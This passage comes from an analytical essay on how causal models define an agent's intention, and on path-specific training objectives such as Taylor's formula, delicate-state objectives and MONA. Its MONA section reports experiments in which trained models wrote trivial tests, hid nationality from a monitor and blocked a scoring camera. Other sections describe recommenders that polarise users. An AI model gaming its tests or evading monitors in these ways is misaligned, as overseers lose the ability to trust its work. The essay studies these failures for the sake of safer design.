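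They suggest that the single variable is appropriate when the agent cannot even imagine hitting the man without killing him. This is close to Harman's limit on dissecting results, and Bennett's reply to Harman also applies. If the agent briefly imagines the man surviving, the case needs a different graph, and the agent no longer intends to kill him.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues had already used the removal test to reach the same conclusion, that the agent on the loop track intends the hit but not the death, and they do not present this as a difficulty. They partly explain why people find it less permissible to throw the switch on the loop track than on an ordinary side track by the probability that the agent intended to harm someone. Since the agent does not intend the death, this explanation works only if the hit itself counts as harm. They therefore need something like Quinn's or McMahan's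 view that it is bad enough to intend to do something to a person that will kill him.

Splitting a variable can also change which *good* outcomes an agent intends. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a student who assigns a utility of 10 to good grades, 10 to a job and −1 to studying. Good grades lead to the job. If the grades were guaranteed, she would get both without studying, so the grades alone form a minimal set and she does not count as intending to get the job. They get the verdict they want by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades give her.

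The same arithmetic gives a stranger result for a cruel terror bomber. Suppose that in the chain he values the deaths for their own sake at 5, so that the raid is worth 14. Refraining is now worth only 10 if the enemy's belief alone is guaranteed, but 15 if the deaths alone are guaranteed. By this definition he intends the deaths but no longer intends the belief, although winning the war still matters twice as much to him as the deaths do.

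Ward and colleagues also accept that the verdict depends on a model, but they require the model to be the agent's own. In their example, another Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. In Louis's model the pedestrian and the uncle are two people, so he does not intend to kill the man he hits.

Louis's beliefs settle this case because he is mistaken about something, whereas the terror bomber knows that the people whose bodies he wrecks will be dead. We can credit him with that knowledge whether we draw the fork or the merged graph, so his beliefs about the raid do not tell us how many variables to use.

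Sometimes we can separate the variables by experiment. Ward and colleagues give a second definition of intention that relies only on behaviour. We fix an outcome and see whether the agent changes its policy. They apply this test to a language model and to earlier experiments with agents trained to play CoinRun, a video game where the player has to collect a coin. In the standard training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When researchers put it directly in front of a trained agent, the agent carried on to the end of the level, so it had not intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course. Moving the coin separated getting it from reaching the end of the level, but no experiment can separate being dead from having a permanently inoperative body.

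### Counting near-certain side effects

Criminal lawyers have long dealt with a similar excuse. The Law Commission of England and Wales describes someone who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He does not aim to kill the passengers but knows that they are virtually certain to die if the bomb explodes. Ashton applies the definitions of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner and of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues to a version in which the bomber owns the plane, the payout is worth 100 to him and his alternative, going shopping, is worth 1. The graph is another fork, with arrows from the explosion to the payout and to the deaths. He would go shopping if the payout were certain anyway, but he would plant the bomb whether or not anyone died. Under both definitions, he intends the payout and the explosion but not the deaths.

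English law does not excuse him for that reason. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) describes two kinds of intent that it recognises. *Direct intent* covers an agent's aims and the means to them, and *oblique intent* covers side effects that the agent knows are virtually certain. A man who bribed a mayor directly intended to corrupt a public official, even if he did it to expose corruption, because the bribe was his means. The passengers' deaths are not a means to the insurance money, so the prosecution has to rely on oblique intent. Under *R v Woollin*, a jury may find that a defendant intended to kill if death or serious injury was virtually certain to result from his actions and he realised this. The US Model Penal Code treats such results as caused "knowingly", one level below "purposely".

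Ashton turns oblique intent into a formal definition that can be added to either of the counterfactual ones. Suppose that an agent directly intends some outcome by doing *a*. She obliquely intends a separate outcome if its probability is above a threshold *C* in at least one of these circumstances:

- she does *a*;
- she does *a* and the outcome she directly intends comes about.

The second alternative covers unreliable weapons. If the bomb on the plane has only a 1.5 per cent chance of going off, the passengers will probably survive. But the owner gets his payout only if the bomb explodes, which would kill them, so he obliquely intends their deaths.

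The definition of oblique intent has an advantage as a reply to the closeness problem, because it does not use the agent's utilities and applies whether the harm lies on the path to the goal (a chain) or on a side branch (a fork). The terror bomber's victims are as certain to die in the fork as in the chain, so he intends their deaths at least obliquely in both. The modeller only has to include the deaths somewhere and get their probability right. Ward and colleagues define only direct intent and deliberately leave out side effects.

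Oblique intent has the disadvantage that Bennett found in every test of certainty. A tactical bomber who is sure that people near the factory will die also obliquely intends their deaths, so oblique intent cannot explain why his raid is easier to justify than a terror raid. The definition also covers trivial side effects. Ashton notes that the plane owner obliquely intends not to go shopping, which is odd but harmless.

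Even the definition of direct intent in Ashton's *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* is very broad. An agent can meet its condition about aims simply by having had an alternative that was less likely to produce the result. Ashton defends this as reflecting how courts infer a person's aim from his actions, as when he points a loaded gun at someone's head and fires. Taken literally, though, the definition would mean that the tactical bomber directly intends the civilians' deaths, since staying at home would have made them less likely.

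Oblique intent also covers people few would want to blame. One example is a father who throws his child from a burning house, knowing that the fall will seriously injure the child but the fire would be fatal. The legal scholar J. C. Smith proposed an exception for results that a person is acting to avoid, which may protect the father. It does not cover the tactical bomber, who does not bomb the factory to save the people nearby. Surgeons also knowingly do serious harm in risky operations that may save the patient's life. Ashton says the law needs something outside a theory of intent to excuse them, and suggests the defence of necessity or the doctrine of double effect.

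Necessity may work as a defence, but appealing to double effect brings back the original problem. The doctrine excuses a surgeon only if the harm is a side effect rather than her means, and oblique intent treats the two alike. To apply the doctrine, a court would have to return to direct intent and decide whether the harm and the means are one variable or two.

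## Training objectives that hold a variable fixed

In the guarantee test, we suppose that something is settled whatever the agent does. A designer can build the same supposition into an artificial agent's training objective.

### Ignoring the effect through one channel

Jessica Taylor and Chris Olah worked out an objective of this kind in 2016. Let A be the agent's action, C the outcome it optimises for, and B the channel it should ignore. For example, C might be an AI's reward signal and B the source code of the program that calculates it. An ordinary reward maximiser would gain by rewriting the code. Taylor and Olah wanted an agent that seeks reward but gets no credit for reward that comes from changing B.

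Their formula uses two copies of the action. Let *d* be the probabilities with which the agent actually chooses its actions, and *d′* some alternative that we want to score:

```
v_d(d′) = E[U(C)],   where   A  ~ d,    B ~ P(B | do(A))
                             A′ ~ d′,   C ~ P(C | do(A′), do(B))
```

One copy, A, comes from the agent's actual behaviour and determines only the channel, while the other, A′, comes from the alternative and determines everything else. ("Do" marks an intervention.) The agent's behaviour *d* is optimal if, when *d* determines the channel, no alternative scores higher than *d*. An optimal *d* always exists, though it may involve choosing at random.

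Suppose the agent outputs 0 or 1, an opponent sees the output and copies it, and the agent earns 1 if the two differ. The agent can never win. Now let the opponent's output be the channel. If the agent always outputs 0, the formula holds the opponent's output fixed at 0, so switching to 1 appears to win. Likewise, if the agent always outputs 1, switching to 0 appears to win. The only optimal policy under the formula is to toss a fair coin, which it values at 0.5 although the agent still earns nothing.

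Taylor's ten-step game has a more useful channel, a shutdown button. At each step, an AI can make a paperclip, shut down for the rest of the game, press the button or destroy it. If the button still works when there are eight paperclips, a human presses it. The AI's utility is the number of paperclips if nobody presses the button, and the number of steps it spends shut down if somebody does. An ordinary maximiser can get a utility of 9 by destroying the button and making paperclips for the remaining nine steps.

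An agent that ignores its effect on the button has no reason to destroy it. Suppose the agent assigns probability *p* to the button being pressed. Shutting down immediately is worth 10*p*. Making paperclips until it sees the button pressed, and then shutting down for the last two steps, is worth 10(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, or 10 − 8*p*. If either option looked better, the agent would always choose it, and the human's response would then make the other option look better. The agent is therefore optimal only when the two options are worth the same, at *p* = 5/9, so it makes paperclips with probability 5/9 and otherwise shuts down immediately.

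The agent's objective scores this behaviour at 50/9, or about 5.6. The agent actually earns 2 when it makes paperclips, because the human then always presses the button, and 0 when it shuts down, because the human then never presses it. The average is about 1.1, whereas making seven paperclips and stopping would have earned 7. The objective protects the button, but it makes the agent plan as if the human's response did not depend on what the agent does.

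The formula also makes the agent ignore evidence about the channel. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a human will press a button. The AI sees the result, then makes either a paperclip, which is useful only if the human presses the button, or a staple, which is useful only if the human doesn't. We would like the AI to use what it saw, but the formula draws B independently of the coin, so the AI always makes whichever product is worth more. Taylor also warned that B would be difficult to define precisely in any practical application.

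### Gaining through a variable and affecting it anyway

An objective like Taylor's is needed only where the agent would otherwise gain through the channel. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) wanted a test for this that excluded outcomes the agent would benefit from but could not bring about. On an earlier definition, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it has no way to do so.

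The instrumental control incentive leaves such cases out. Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain it by giving the agent two copies of its decision, much as Taylor did. One copy affects the world only through a variable X, and the other affects it in every other way. The agent has the incentive if the copy that works through X makes a difference to its utility. In the formal definition of Everitt and colleagues, this means that for every optimal policy there is some alternative decision *d* such that

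E[U with X as *d* would have made it] ≠ E[U].

For the recommender's political posts, the two sides are 8 and 13 clicks, so it has an instrumental control incentive over opinion.

The graphical criterion for an incentive is a directed path from the decision through the variable to the utility. It is most useful for ruling incentives out, because no choice of functions can create the incentive without such a path, while the actual functions may not create it even when the path exists. Ward and colleagues showed that intention, as defined by the guarantee test, requires the same path. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) extended this result to a mirror-image definition, in which the agent loses control of the variable instead of having the outcome guaranteed. An objective that cuts the path therefore removes the incentive and both kinds of intention.

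The agent can still affect the variable after the path is cut, and Carey defines an *impact incentive* to cover this. We choose a baseline policy and a distance measure between values of the variable. There is an impact incentive if, for some setting of the background factors, every optimal policy leaves the variable more than a chosen distance from where the baseline would have left it. A graph admits such an incentive whenever the variable and the utility are both downstream of the decision, even if neither affects the other. The deaths near the tactical bomber's factory fit this description.

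A designer who wants to limit the impact itself can subtract a penalty for it. The table compares the three objectives in two versions of the recommender example, one where political posts directly reduce clicks by two and one where they directly add two. The penalty is 8 clicks if the user's opinion ends up different from what it would have been with apolitical posts.

| Objective | Political posts cost two clicks: apolitical / political | Political posts add two clicks: apolitical / political |
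|---|---|---|
| Plain clicks | 10 / 13 | 10 / 17 |
| Opinion held at its default | 10 / 8 | 10 / 12 |
| Clicks minus the penalty | 10 / 5 | 10 / 9 |

Only the penalty keeps the user from being polarised in both versions. But someone has to choose its size, and a penalty of 6 would have failed in the second version. The penalty also gives the agent a new instrumental control incentive, to steer the user's opinion towards the baseline. Carey thinks this is appropriate when we know how the variable should behave and want to prevent any drift, for example when we want a recommender to resist political campaigners who are using the site to radicalise people. Carey recommends holding the variable fixed if we object only to manipulation and are happy for users to discover new interests.

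### Delicate state

Farquhar and colleagues developed path-specific objectives for parts of the world they call *delicate*. A delicate state is subtle, meaning it is hard to specify a reward for it, and manipulable, meaning an agent can easily do harm by deliberately influencing it.

A state can be subtle for several reasons. Its values may have no defensible ranking, as with political opinions, or they may have one that the designers don't trust themselves to write down. If the state is the mechanism that delivers rewards, the agent might alter it to remove the penalty for doing so. The law may forbid a reward, as when a trading system would profit by moving a market price. Designers may also want to keep roles separate, as we do when we ask judges to apply the law without considering the political consequences.

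Removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if the state is also *stable*, meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable but manipulable state to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. A program that makes people type a command before it deletes their files also protects the files from accidents but not from sabotage.

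Stability partly serves the same purpose as proportionality in the doctrine of double effect. A tactical bomber must weigh the civilians' deaths against the value of destroying the factory, but an agent with a path-specific objective doesn't weigh its side effects on the delicate state at all, so the designer has to be confident beforehand that those effects will be mild.

It is hard to justify confidence that a state is stable, because no number of harmless examples can prove it and a single example of ordinary behaviour with bad results disproves it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already face influences from many directions. They add that this could fail if the posts that interest a user most happen to be the ones that radicalise him, since a recommender would then show him those posts just because they interest him.

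### Computing the score

Farquhar and colleagues extend the calculation from the recommender example to several time steps. They divide the state at each step into a delicate part, Z, and a robust part, S, and assume a policy for the agent's later actions. The score for a candidate action *a* is then U(*a*, Z(*ā*)), the total reward for taking *a* if Z took the same value at every step as it would under a default action *ā*. Logicians and statisticians call this a *nested* counterfactual because it places one supposition inside another. Nobody can observe the score directly because no real episode contains both actions, so the agent needs a model or further assumptions to estimate it.

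In the graph, the designer cuts the arrows into Z from both the action and the robust state. Otherwise the agent could still gain by changing Z through the robust state. For instance, a recommender might make users more loyal to the site so that longer visits would gradually change their opinions.

A fault in Taylor's formula made the AI ignore the coin. Calculating the default from the same background factors as the rest of the score avoids this. If the coin has come up heads, the default also assumes heads, so the agent expects the human to press the button, and it makes a paperclip. The agent can respond to whatever affects the channel but has no reason to affect the channel.

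Farquhar and colleagues propose three ways to estimate the default:

| Method | Default value of the delicate state | When it is suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | What a trusted policy would have led to | The designer can simulate the whole system |
| State baseline | What a rule for its usual development predicts | The designer knows how the state tends to change |
| Fixed state | The value it has now, or had at the start | The state changes little |

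They consider the policy baseline the most principled of the three methods and the other two rougher substitutes. Whichever the designer uses, the default must not depend on anything the current action affects, or the agent could gain by influencing the default.

The methods can lead to different recommendations. Suppose the user who will become polarised whatever the site shows would, once polarised, click four more times on political posts because they enjoy them. With a policy baseline, the default opinion is 1, so apolitical posts score 15 and political posts 17. If we freeze the opinion at its starting value of 0, apolitical posts score 10 and political posts 8. The recommender therefore shows this user political posts under the policy baseline but not when the opinion is frozen, although the designer has held the same variable fixed in both cases.

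Several earlier safety proposals differ mainly in their choice of default. One remedy for the risk that an agent will tamper with its own reward function is to judge future states by its current reward function, which is a fixed-state method. Another proposal, *decoupled approval*, rewards the agent for an action other than the one it took, drawn from the same policy. Like Taylor's formula, this uses the agent's own behaviour as the baseline, but it takes a separate sample.

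For recommender systems, Everitt and colleagues suggested replacing real clicks with clicks predicted from a separately trained model of the user's original opinions. To keep the effects of earlier posts out of the model, they proposed training it to predict the clicks each post would get if the site offered it alone. One reader, commenting on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual Control Incentives* (2021), objected that real sites learn from long click histories pooled across many users. Such data make it hard to tell original opinions from influenced ones, but learning from only one post per user would discard most of the data.

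### The barging agent and the drifting users

Farquhar and colleagues tested their objective in two simulations. In the first, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can get past only by knocking the person into a river. The delicate state is the person's position.

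A standard agent barges, takes the short way and earns 10. The path-specific agent scores every plan as if the person were still on the path. It therefore scores barging and taking the short way at zero, so it takes the long way and earns 1. Its reward is lower because the reward function leaves out what happens to the person. If we add a penalty of 11 for barging, the standard agent's total falls to −1 and the path-specific agent's stays at 1.

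The researchers then made the agent act at random a tenth of the time, so it sometimes barged by accident. Once the person was in the river, the agent treated that as the new default and took the short way. Its average reward rose to 1.43, or 0.9 with the penalty for barging. The agent will therefore take advantage of a harm it had no incentive to cause. This is often what we want from an agent that has to adapt to events, but its objective would not reward it for pulling the person out.

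The second simulation, which Krueger and colleagues designed earlier, has ten types of user and ten types of article. A recommender gets a reward of 1 for each click. Users who get good recommendations visit more often, and users become more interested in whatever topics they see. The recommenders are small neural networks that learn by trial and error, and every ten steps copies of the best ones replace the worst. This selection favors recommenders whose users have become easier to predict.

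Farquhar and colleagues treated the users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty to the site as robust. They changed only the score used to select recommenders, calculating it as if preferences had stayed at their default. Over 100 random seeds, all three ways of estimating the default slowed the drift in preferences, and the policy baseline slowed it slightly more than the other two. The recommendations remained about as accurate, loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15 per cent longer.

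Users' preferences still drifted, however. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, because the simulation makes users like whatever they see. An accurate recommender causes more, since it shows people the same topics repeatedly, whether or not it gains by doing so. Preferences in this simulation are therefore not stable, and the objective removes one cause of drift but leaves another in place.

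Another comment on Armstrong and Gorman's post gives a simpler case in which the objective changes what a recommender shows. A site suggests five posts in turn, and the user leaves as soon as one fails to interest him. He clicks on a post about cats with probability 0.5. He clicks on a first post about pandas with probability 0.4, but reading it makes him so keen on pandas that he will click on every later post about them.

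Five panda posts earn 2 clicks on average, and five cat posts earn about 0.97. If the training objective holds the user's opinion of pandas fixed, each panda post has a 0.4 chance of a click, so the five posts together score only about 0.66 and the recommender chooses cats. It loses half the available clicks, all of which depended on changing the user's tastes. But if every post on the site changed people's opinions, no way of scoring the posts could prevent the recommender from influencing its users.

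Armstrong and Gorman themselves had a more serious worry, arguing that when a held-fixed variable is correlated with the utility, the agent may learn to behave as if it were manipulating that variable on purpose. Everitt and his co-authors agreed that the agent can still influence the variable as a side effect, and added the word "instrumental" to the name of their incentive to make this clear.

### Leaving later consequences to an overseer

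A method from 2025 applies the same reasoning to language models. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent can take a step now because it will make later steps pay better, for example by weakening the checks on its future work. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove this incentive by training the agent to maximise only the reward for its current step. To keep it from becoming short-sighted, they add an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later:

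score = immediate reward + overseer's approval.

MONA leaves later states out of the score and uses a prediction in their place, rather than holding those states at a default value. The MONA paper proves that a MONA agent has a control incentive only over the state and rewards of the current step, whereas an ordinary agent has one over every later state and reward.

They compared the two kinds of training in three settings:

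- A version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code, which they scored with those tests. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests that almost any code would pass. Under MONA, it earned less measured reward but did much better on good tests that the researchers had kept back.
- A language model summarised loan applications and then decided on them, while a monitor checked the summaries for any mention of nationality, which helped to predict how the loans would perform. Ordinary training taught it to encode nationality secretly, and MONA did not.
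- In a small grid world, an ordinary agent learned to block the camera that recorded its score so that it could score twice. The MONA agent scored once, as intended.

These are better tests of the idea than the ice-cream example, because two of them use real language models and the harmful strategies emerged in training. But the researchers designed each setting around a harmful strategy that takes at least two steps, which MONA should prevent. MONA cannot prevent harm that is rewarded within a single step, such as flattering a user, and the agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the step it is taking. What MONA prevents therefore depends on how the task is divided into steps. If the model had written its tests and code in one step, trivial tests would presumably have increased its reward under MONA too.

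A drawback of MONA is that the agent will not learn even an excellent strategy if the overseer fails to appreciate it. The researchers did not recommend the method for AI systems of January 2025, because the risks from those systems were still limited. They meant it for agents whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

The overseer's approval must not depend on the actual outcome of the agent's action. When the researchers let it, strategies that exploited the reward over several steps could return, even though the agent was still maximising one step at a time. An example that Carey credits to Paul Christiano helps explain this. A Q-learner is a program that learns to estimate the long-term reward from each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. If we model the whole program as the agent, it has an instrumental control incentive over the next state of the world. If we model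 only the part that picks the highest estimate as the agent, the path through the next state disappears from the graph, and so does the incentive.

The program behaves the same under both descriptions, and its influence on the next state may be just as closely tuned to its reward. An overseer who learns from outcomes has the same role as the Q-learner's estimates. So a missing path is reassuring only if the graph includes whatever process produced the score.

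### Who supplies the graph

The criterion and the objectives, like the formal tests of intention, need a finished graph, a point *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) makes about the analysis of Everitt and colleagues. Experiments can supply some of the arrows. *Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) describes a way for a learning agent to find out which parts of its observations it can influence. The method overrides the agent's actions with chosen values and checks whether the distribution of each observed quantity changes at some later time. In its basic form, it assumes that each quantity is either fully under the agent's influence or fully outside it, and that the causal structure stays the same during the test. The method could help a designer find the part of a path that leads from the action to a variable. But it takes the list of quantities as given, so it cannot help the designer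 decide whether "opinion" should be one of them.

Farquhar and colleagues list this as one obstacle to using path-specific objectives. A designer must define the graph's vertices, they write, and in real settings "it is unclear how to carve up reality". Their simulation avoided the problem because they could read each user type's interest in each topic from a table of numbers and hold the whole table fixed. On a real site, the designer would have to decide whether a user's preferences include moods, habits or how long he can concentrate, and then find a way to measure them.

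They also call choosing what to treat as delicate a complicated ethical decision, and they had to make that decision even in the simulation. They classed loyalty as robust because they thought it fair for a site to win loyalty by serving people well. A critic who thinks such sites are addictive would class it as delicate, and the same recommender would then gain nothing from bringing people back.

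## How splitting, merging or redefining a variable changes what is screened off

A designer who reclassifies loyalty as delicate changes what the recommender can gain. Splitting, merging or redefining a variable that the objective already holds fixed can change those gains just as much.

### Which gains stop counting

Suppose an agent compares an action *a* with the default action *ā*, and the designer holds Z fixed. The agent's gain divides into a part that passes through Z and a remainder:

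```
U(a, Z(a)) − U(ā, Z(ā))  =   [U(a, Z(a)) − U(a, Z(ā))]    screened off
                           + [U(a, Z(ā)) − U(ā, Z(ā))]    still counted
```

The recommender's political posts polarise the user and raise clicks from 10 to 13, a total gain of three. Holding the user's opinion fixed screens off a gain of five clicks (13 − 8) and still counts a loss of two (8 − 10).

Holding a variable fixed therefore removes the reward for influence that reaches the utility only through that variable, and leaves the reward for all other influence. If a designer holds a *harm* fixed but the utility does not depend on the harm, the first bracket is zero and the objective is unchanged. The objective can still fully reward whatever brings the harm about, because that affects the utility by another route.

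Splitting a variable can open a path from the decision to the utility that avoids the variables held fixed. A single directed path is enough to make a control incentive possible. Everitt and colleagues prove this by letting each variable along the path copy the one before it and setting everything else to zero, so that the utility equals the decision. If a designer splits a variable into ten parts and holds nine of them fixed, the whole incentive may therefore still operate through the tenth.

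### A person on the path, on the bank or in the river

In the barging experiment, the person is either on the path or in the river, so the agent cannot move the person without doing harm. An invented extension adds a third position, on the riverbank. The person starts on the path, and anyone who ends up in the river drowns. The agent can now follow one of three plans:

- take the long way, which pays 1;
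- barge the person into the river and take the short way, which pays 10;
- ask the person to step onto the bank and take the short way, which pays 8 because the ice cream melts a little in the meantime.

The short way pays nothing while the person is on the path. The table gives the scores under five ways of evaluating the plans.

| Evaluation | Long way | Barge | Ask | The agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
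| Plain reward | 1 | 10 | 8 | Barge |
| "Drowned" held at "no" | 1 | 10 | 8 | Barge |
| Position held at "path" | 1 | 0 | 0 | Long way |
| "River" counted as "path" | 1 | 0 | 8 | Ask |
| "River" counted as "bank" | 1 | 10 | 8 | Barge |

Holding "drowned" fixed does not change the reward, which depends on whether the person has left the path. Drowning happens afterwards, on a side branch of the graph, so an evaluator who pretends that nobody drowned still finds the path clear.

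Holding the person's whole position fixed stops the agent from barging. But the agent also gets no credit for asking politely, because that works by changing the person's position too. So it gets a reward of 1 when it could have had 8 without hurting anyone.

The designer can get the agent to ask by replacing a single value, so that the evaluation treats a person in the river as if they were still on the path and leaves the other positions unchanged. Barging then appears to leave the path blocked, while asking clears it as usual. The replacement has to be "path" because a person counted as standing on the bank is out of the agent's way, and barging would score 10 again.

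We can get the same result by splitting position into two yes-or-no variables, "in the river" and "on the bank", and holding only the first at "no" (though nobody can be in both places at once). In this story, "in the river" and "drowned" are true of the same victims. But holding "in the river" fixed removes the whole reward for barging, because falling into the river is how the person leaves the path, while holding "drowned" fixed removes none of it.

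### What replacing one value leaves in place

Ward and colleagues describe something similar, although they use it to illustrate interventions, not as a training objective. In their recommender example, a user likes either comedy or drama and watches whatever matches that taste, but also watches anything addictive. The system gets a reward of 1 whenever the user watches, so matching the user's taste and showing addictive content earn the same reward. They then model a user who isn't tempted by addictive content by changing the function for watching so that the user watches only what matches. Matching still earns 1, but addictive content earns nothing. If a designer instead held watching fixed, all content would earn the same reward, and the system would have no incentive to learn the user's taste.

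The partial interventions in their definition of intention depend on the circumstances in which the agent acts, but the replacement in the barging example depends on the value the action produces.

Replacing one value removes only the reward for putting people in the river. The path from the action through the person's position to the reward is still there, so the graph no longer guarantees that the agent lacks a control incentive over the position. The agent does have one, since it asks in order to move the person. It would falsely shout that the path was collapsing if that moved the person faster and so earned it 9.

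The agent loses the reward if someone drowns, but unlike a person, it does not count the drowning itself as a loss. Suppose that barging pushes nine in ten people onto the bank and one in ten into the river. Barging then scores 0.9 × 10, or 9, which is still higher than the score for asking.

The designer also has to know which values are harmful. Suppose a ditch full of thorns lies on the other side of the path. If the evaluation covers only the river, barging the person into the ditch scores 10. Holding the person's whole position fixed would cover the ditch even if nobody had thought of it.

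This is a drawback because Farquhar and colleagues developed their objectives for states whose values designers cannot rank, or do not trust themselves to rank. Separating the bank from the river already ranks positions crudely. That is easy for positions beside a river but much harder for political opinions, where most of the problem is telling harmless persuasion from manipulation. A designer who cannot make the distinction may have to hold the whole variable fixed and lose harmless ways to influence it.

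The agent's sensors also matter. If its only record of the person is whether the path is clear, "bank" and "river" are the same value, and no rule based on that record can treat them differently.

### Two users with one average

A variable can also fail by being too coarse. Take a site with two users, whose opinions *x* and *y* on some issue lie between −1 and 1, and suppose that

clicks = *x*² + *y*².

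Both users start at 0. The designer wants to stop the recommender from gaining by changing opinions and holds the average opinion at 0.

The recommender can still drive one user's opinion to 1 and the other's to −1. The average opinion remains 0, so holding it at 0 doesn't change the score, which is 2, the highest possible. If the designer holds each opinion at 0 instead, every policy scores 0.

A change of variables shows where the gain comes from. Let *m* be the average and *s* half the difference between the two opinions, so that *x* = *m* + *s* and *y* = *m* − *s*. Then

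*x*² + *y*² = 2*m*² + 2*s*².

Holding *m* at 0 removes the first term but leaves the second. The problem grows with more users, because the average is still a single number. For *n* users, the sum of the squared opinions is *n* times the squared average plus the sum of the squared distances from the average, and holding the average fixed does not fix any of those distances.

| What the recommender does | Actual clicks | Score with *m* at 0 and *s* unchanged | Score with both opinions at 0 |
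|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves both users at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moves both users to 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Moves one user to 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Moves the users to 1 and −1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The toy formula for clicks is close to published models. *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (Rossi, Polderman and Frasca, 2018) has each article take one side of an issue, +1 or −1, and a user click with probability ½ + ½ × opinion × position. A neutral user clicks half the time whatever the site shows, while a user at either extreme always clicks on articles from their own side. *Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization* (Chandrasekaran, De Pasquale and colleagues, 2024) also allows positions between the extremes. If both users see articles that match their opinions exactly, the expected number of clicks is 1 + ½(*x*² + *y*²), which rises and falls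 with the toy formula.

Simulated recommenders can learn to make this kind of gain. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, trained a standard Q-learning algorithm to recommend political content. It consistently learned to polarise users with its early recommendations, because it could then get clicks more reliably by showing them the views it had encouraged. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a recommender deliberately trained to polarise users. It moved users into two groups, near −0.8 and 0.8 on the belief scale, although nearly half of the users who started in the centre left the site. If the two groups were equal in size, the average belief would be about 0.

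Chandrasekaran and colleagues avoid the weakness of averages by penalising each user's distance from moderate opinions and adding up the penalties. In its simplest form, their measure of polarisation is the sum of the squared opinions. It equals 2 for users at 1 and −1, whose average opinion is 0.

Holding each opinion fixed removes the gain from polarising people but may not prevent the polarisation. In the model of Rossi and colleagues, a user's next opinion is a weighted average of their original opinion, their current one and the position of the latest article. Suppose two users start at 0.4 and −0.4, and the original opinion and the articles have equal weight. Articles that agree with a user get 0.7 clicks and articles that disagree get 0.3, so even a recommender that holds both opinions at their starting values will show each user only articles they agree with. Their opinions will drift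 to 0.7 and −0.7. Clicks per article will rise to 0.85 as a result, even though the recommender's objective doesn't count the increase. To slow such a drift, the designer has to change what the site shows. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) does this by occasionally recommending content that differs from the user's opinion, which keeps opinions away from the extremes but somewhat reduces engagement.

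### Total cholesterol

Another defect of the instruction to hold the average at 0 is that it doesn't determine the number of clicks, which the example of opposite extremes hides. Suppose the recommender has moved both users to 1, and we want to score this as if the average were 0. We could lower both opinions to 0, which gives no clicks, or leave the first user at 1 and move the second to −1, which gives two. The table above avoids this choice only by stipulating that *s* stays the same, which the words "average opinion" don't require.

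Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, call the manipulation of a variable *ambiguous* when setting its value does not settle the values of the underlying causes. Their example is total cholesterol, which combines low-density lipoprotein (LDL), which promotes heart disease, and high-density lipoprotein (HDL), which protects against it. They assign these hypothetical risks:

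| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

If a doctor brings a patient's total to "medium", the patient's risk may be 0.1 or 0.8. The overall risk in the imagined population is about 0.48, so the same instruction could greatly help or seriously harm the patient. A randomised trial would measure only the risk that followed from the particular drug or diet it used, so its result would not reveal that another way of reaching the same total could have had the opposite effect.

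*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) describes trials that ran into this difficulty after assigning patients to diets that raised or lowered total cholesterol. Some trials found that higher total cholesterol increased heart disease, while others found that it reduced it. The diets had changed different kinds of cholesterol. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) argues that there may be no adequate causal graph containing only total cholesterol and heart disease. The two are correlated, so an arrow has to join them, but neither direction gives correct predictions for all the interventions the paper considers.

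Setting HDL and LDL determines their total, and setting both users' opinions determines the average, but setting the total or the average does not determine its components. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) makes the same point about the brain: the exact firing times of all the neurons determine whether a 30-hertz rhythm is present, but the rhythm's presence does not determine when each neuron fires. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) applies the point to averages in general and suggests that an easy repair is unlikely, because in everyday causal talk the effect of changing a large-scale variable often depends heavily on how someone changes it.

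When a doctor changes a patient's cholesterol, the ambiguity is resolved because the change produces a particular mixture of HDL and LDL. A recommender's designer only calculates a score, so the designer has to supply the missing detail in the calculation. If a programmer does this without noticing, for instance by subtracting the same amount from every user's opinion, that choice still determines which kinds of influence the recommender can benefit from.

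### When a coarse variable is good enough

Not every total or average has this problem. In a second version of their example, Spirtes and Scheines give both mixtures with a medium total the same risk of heart disease, 0.3, so how the doctor reaches that total no longer matters for heart disease. They also include another disease that depends on HDL alone, and its risk is still 0.9 or 0.2 depending on the mixture. The same manipulation can therefore be ambiguous for one outcome but not for another. *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) generalises the requirement: it makes sense to merge detailed variables into one only if they "work the same way" under the interventions the model allows.

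*Variable Definition and Independent Components*, by Casini, Moneta and Capasso (2021), uses Reichenbach's sense of screening off to explain the difference. In their example, dairy products raise LDL but not HDL. If two people have the same total cholesterol, knowing which of them eats more dairy still helps to predict who will develop heart disease, so the total does not screen off diet from disease. Likewise, we can't tell from an average opinion of 0 whether the users click twice or not at all.

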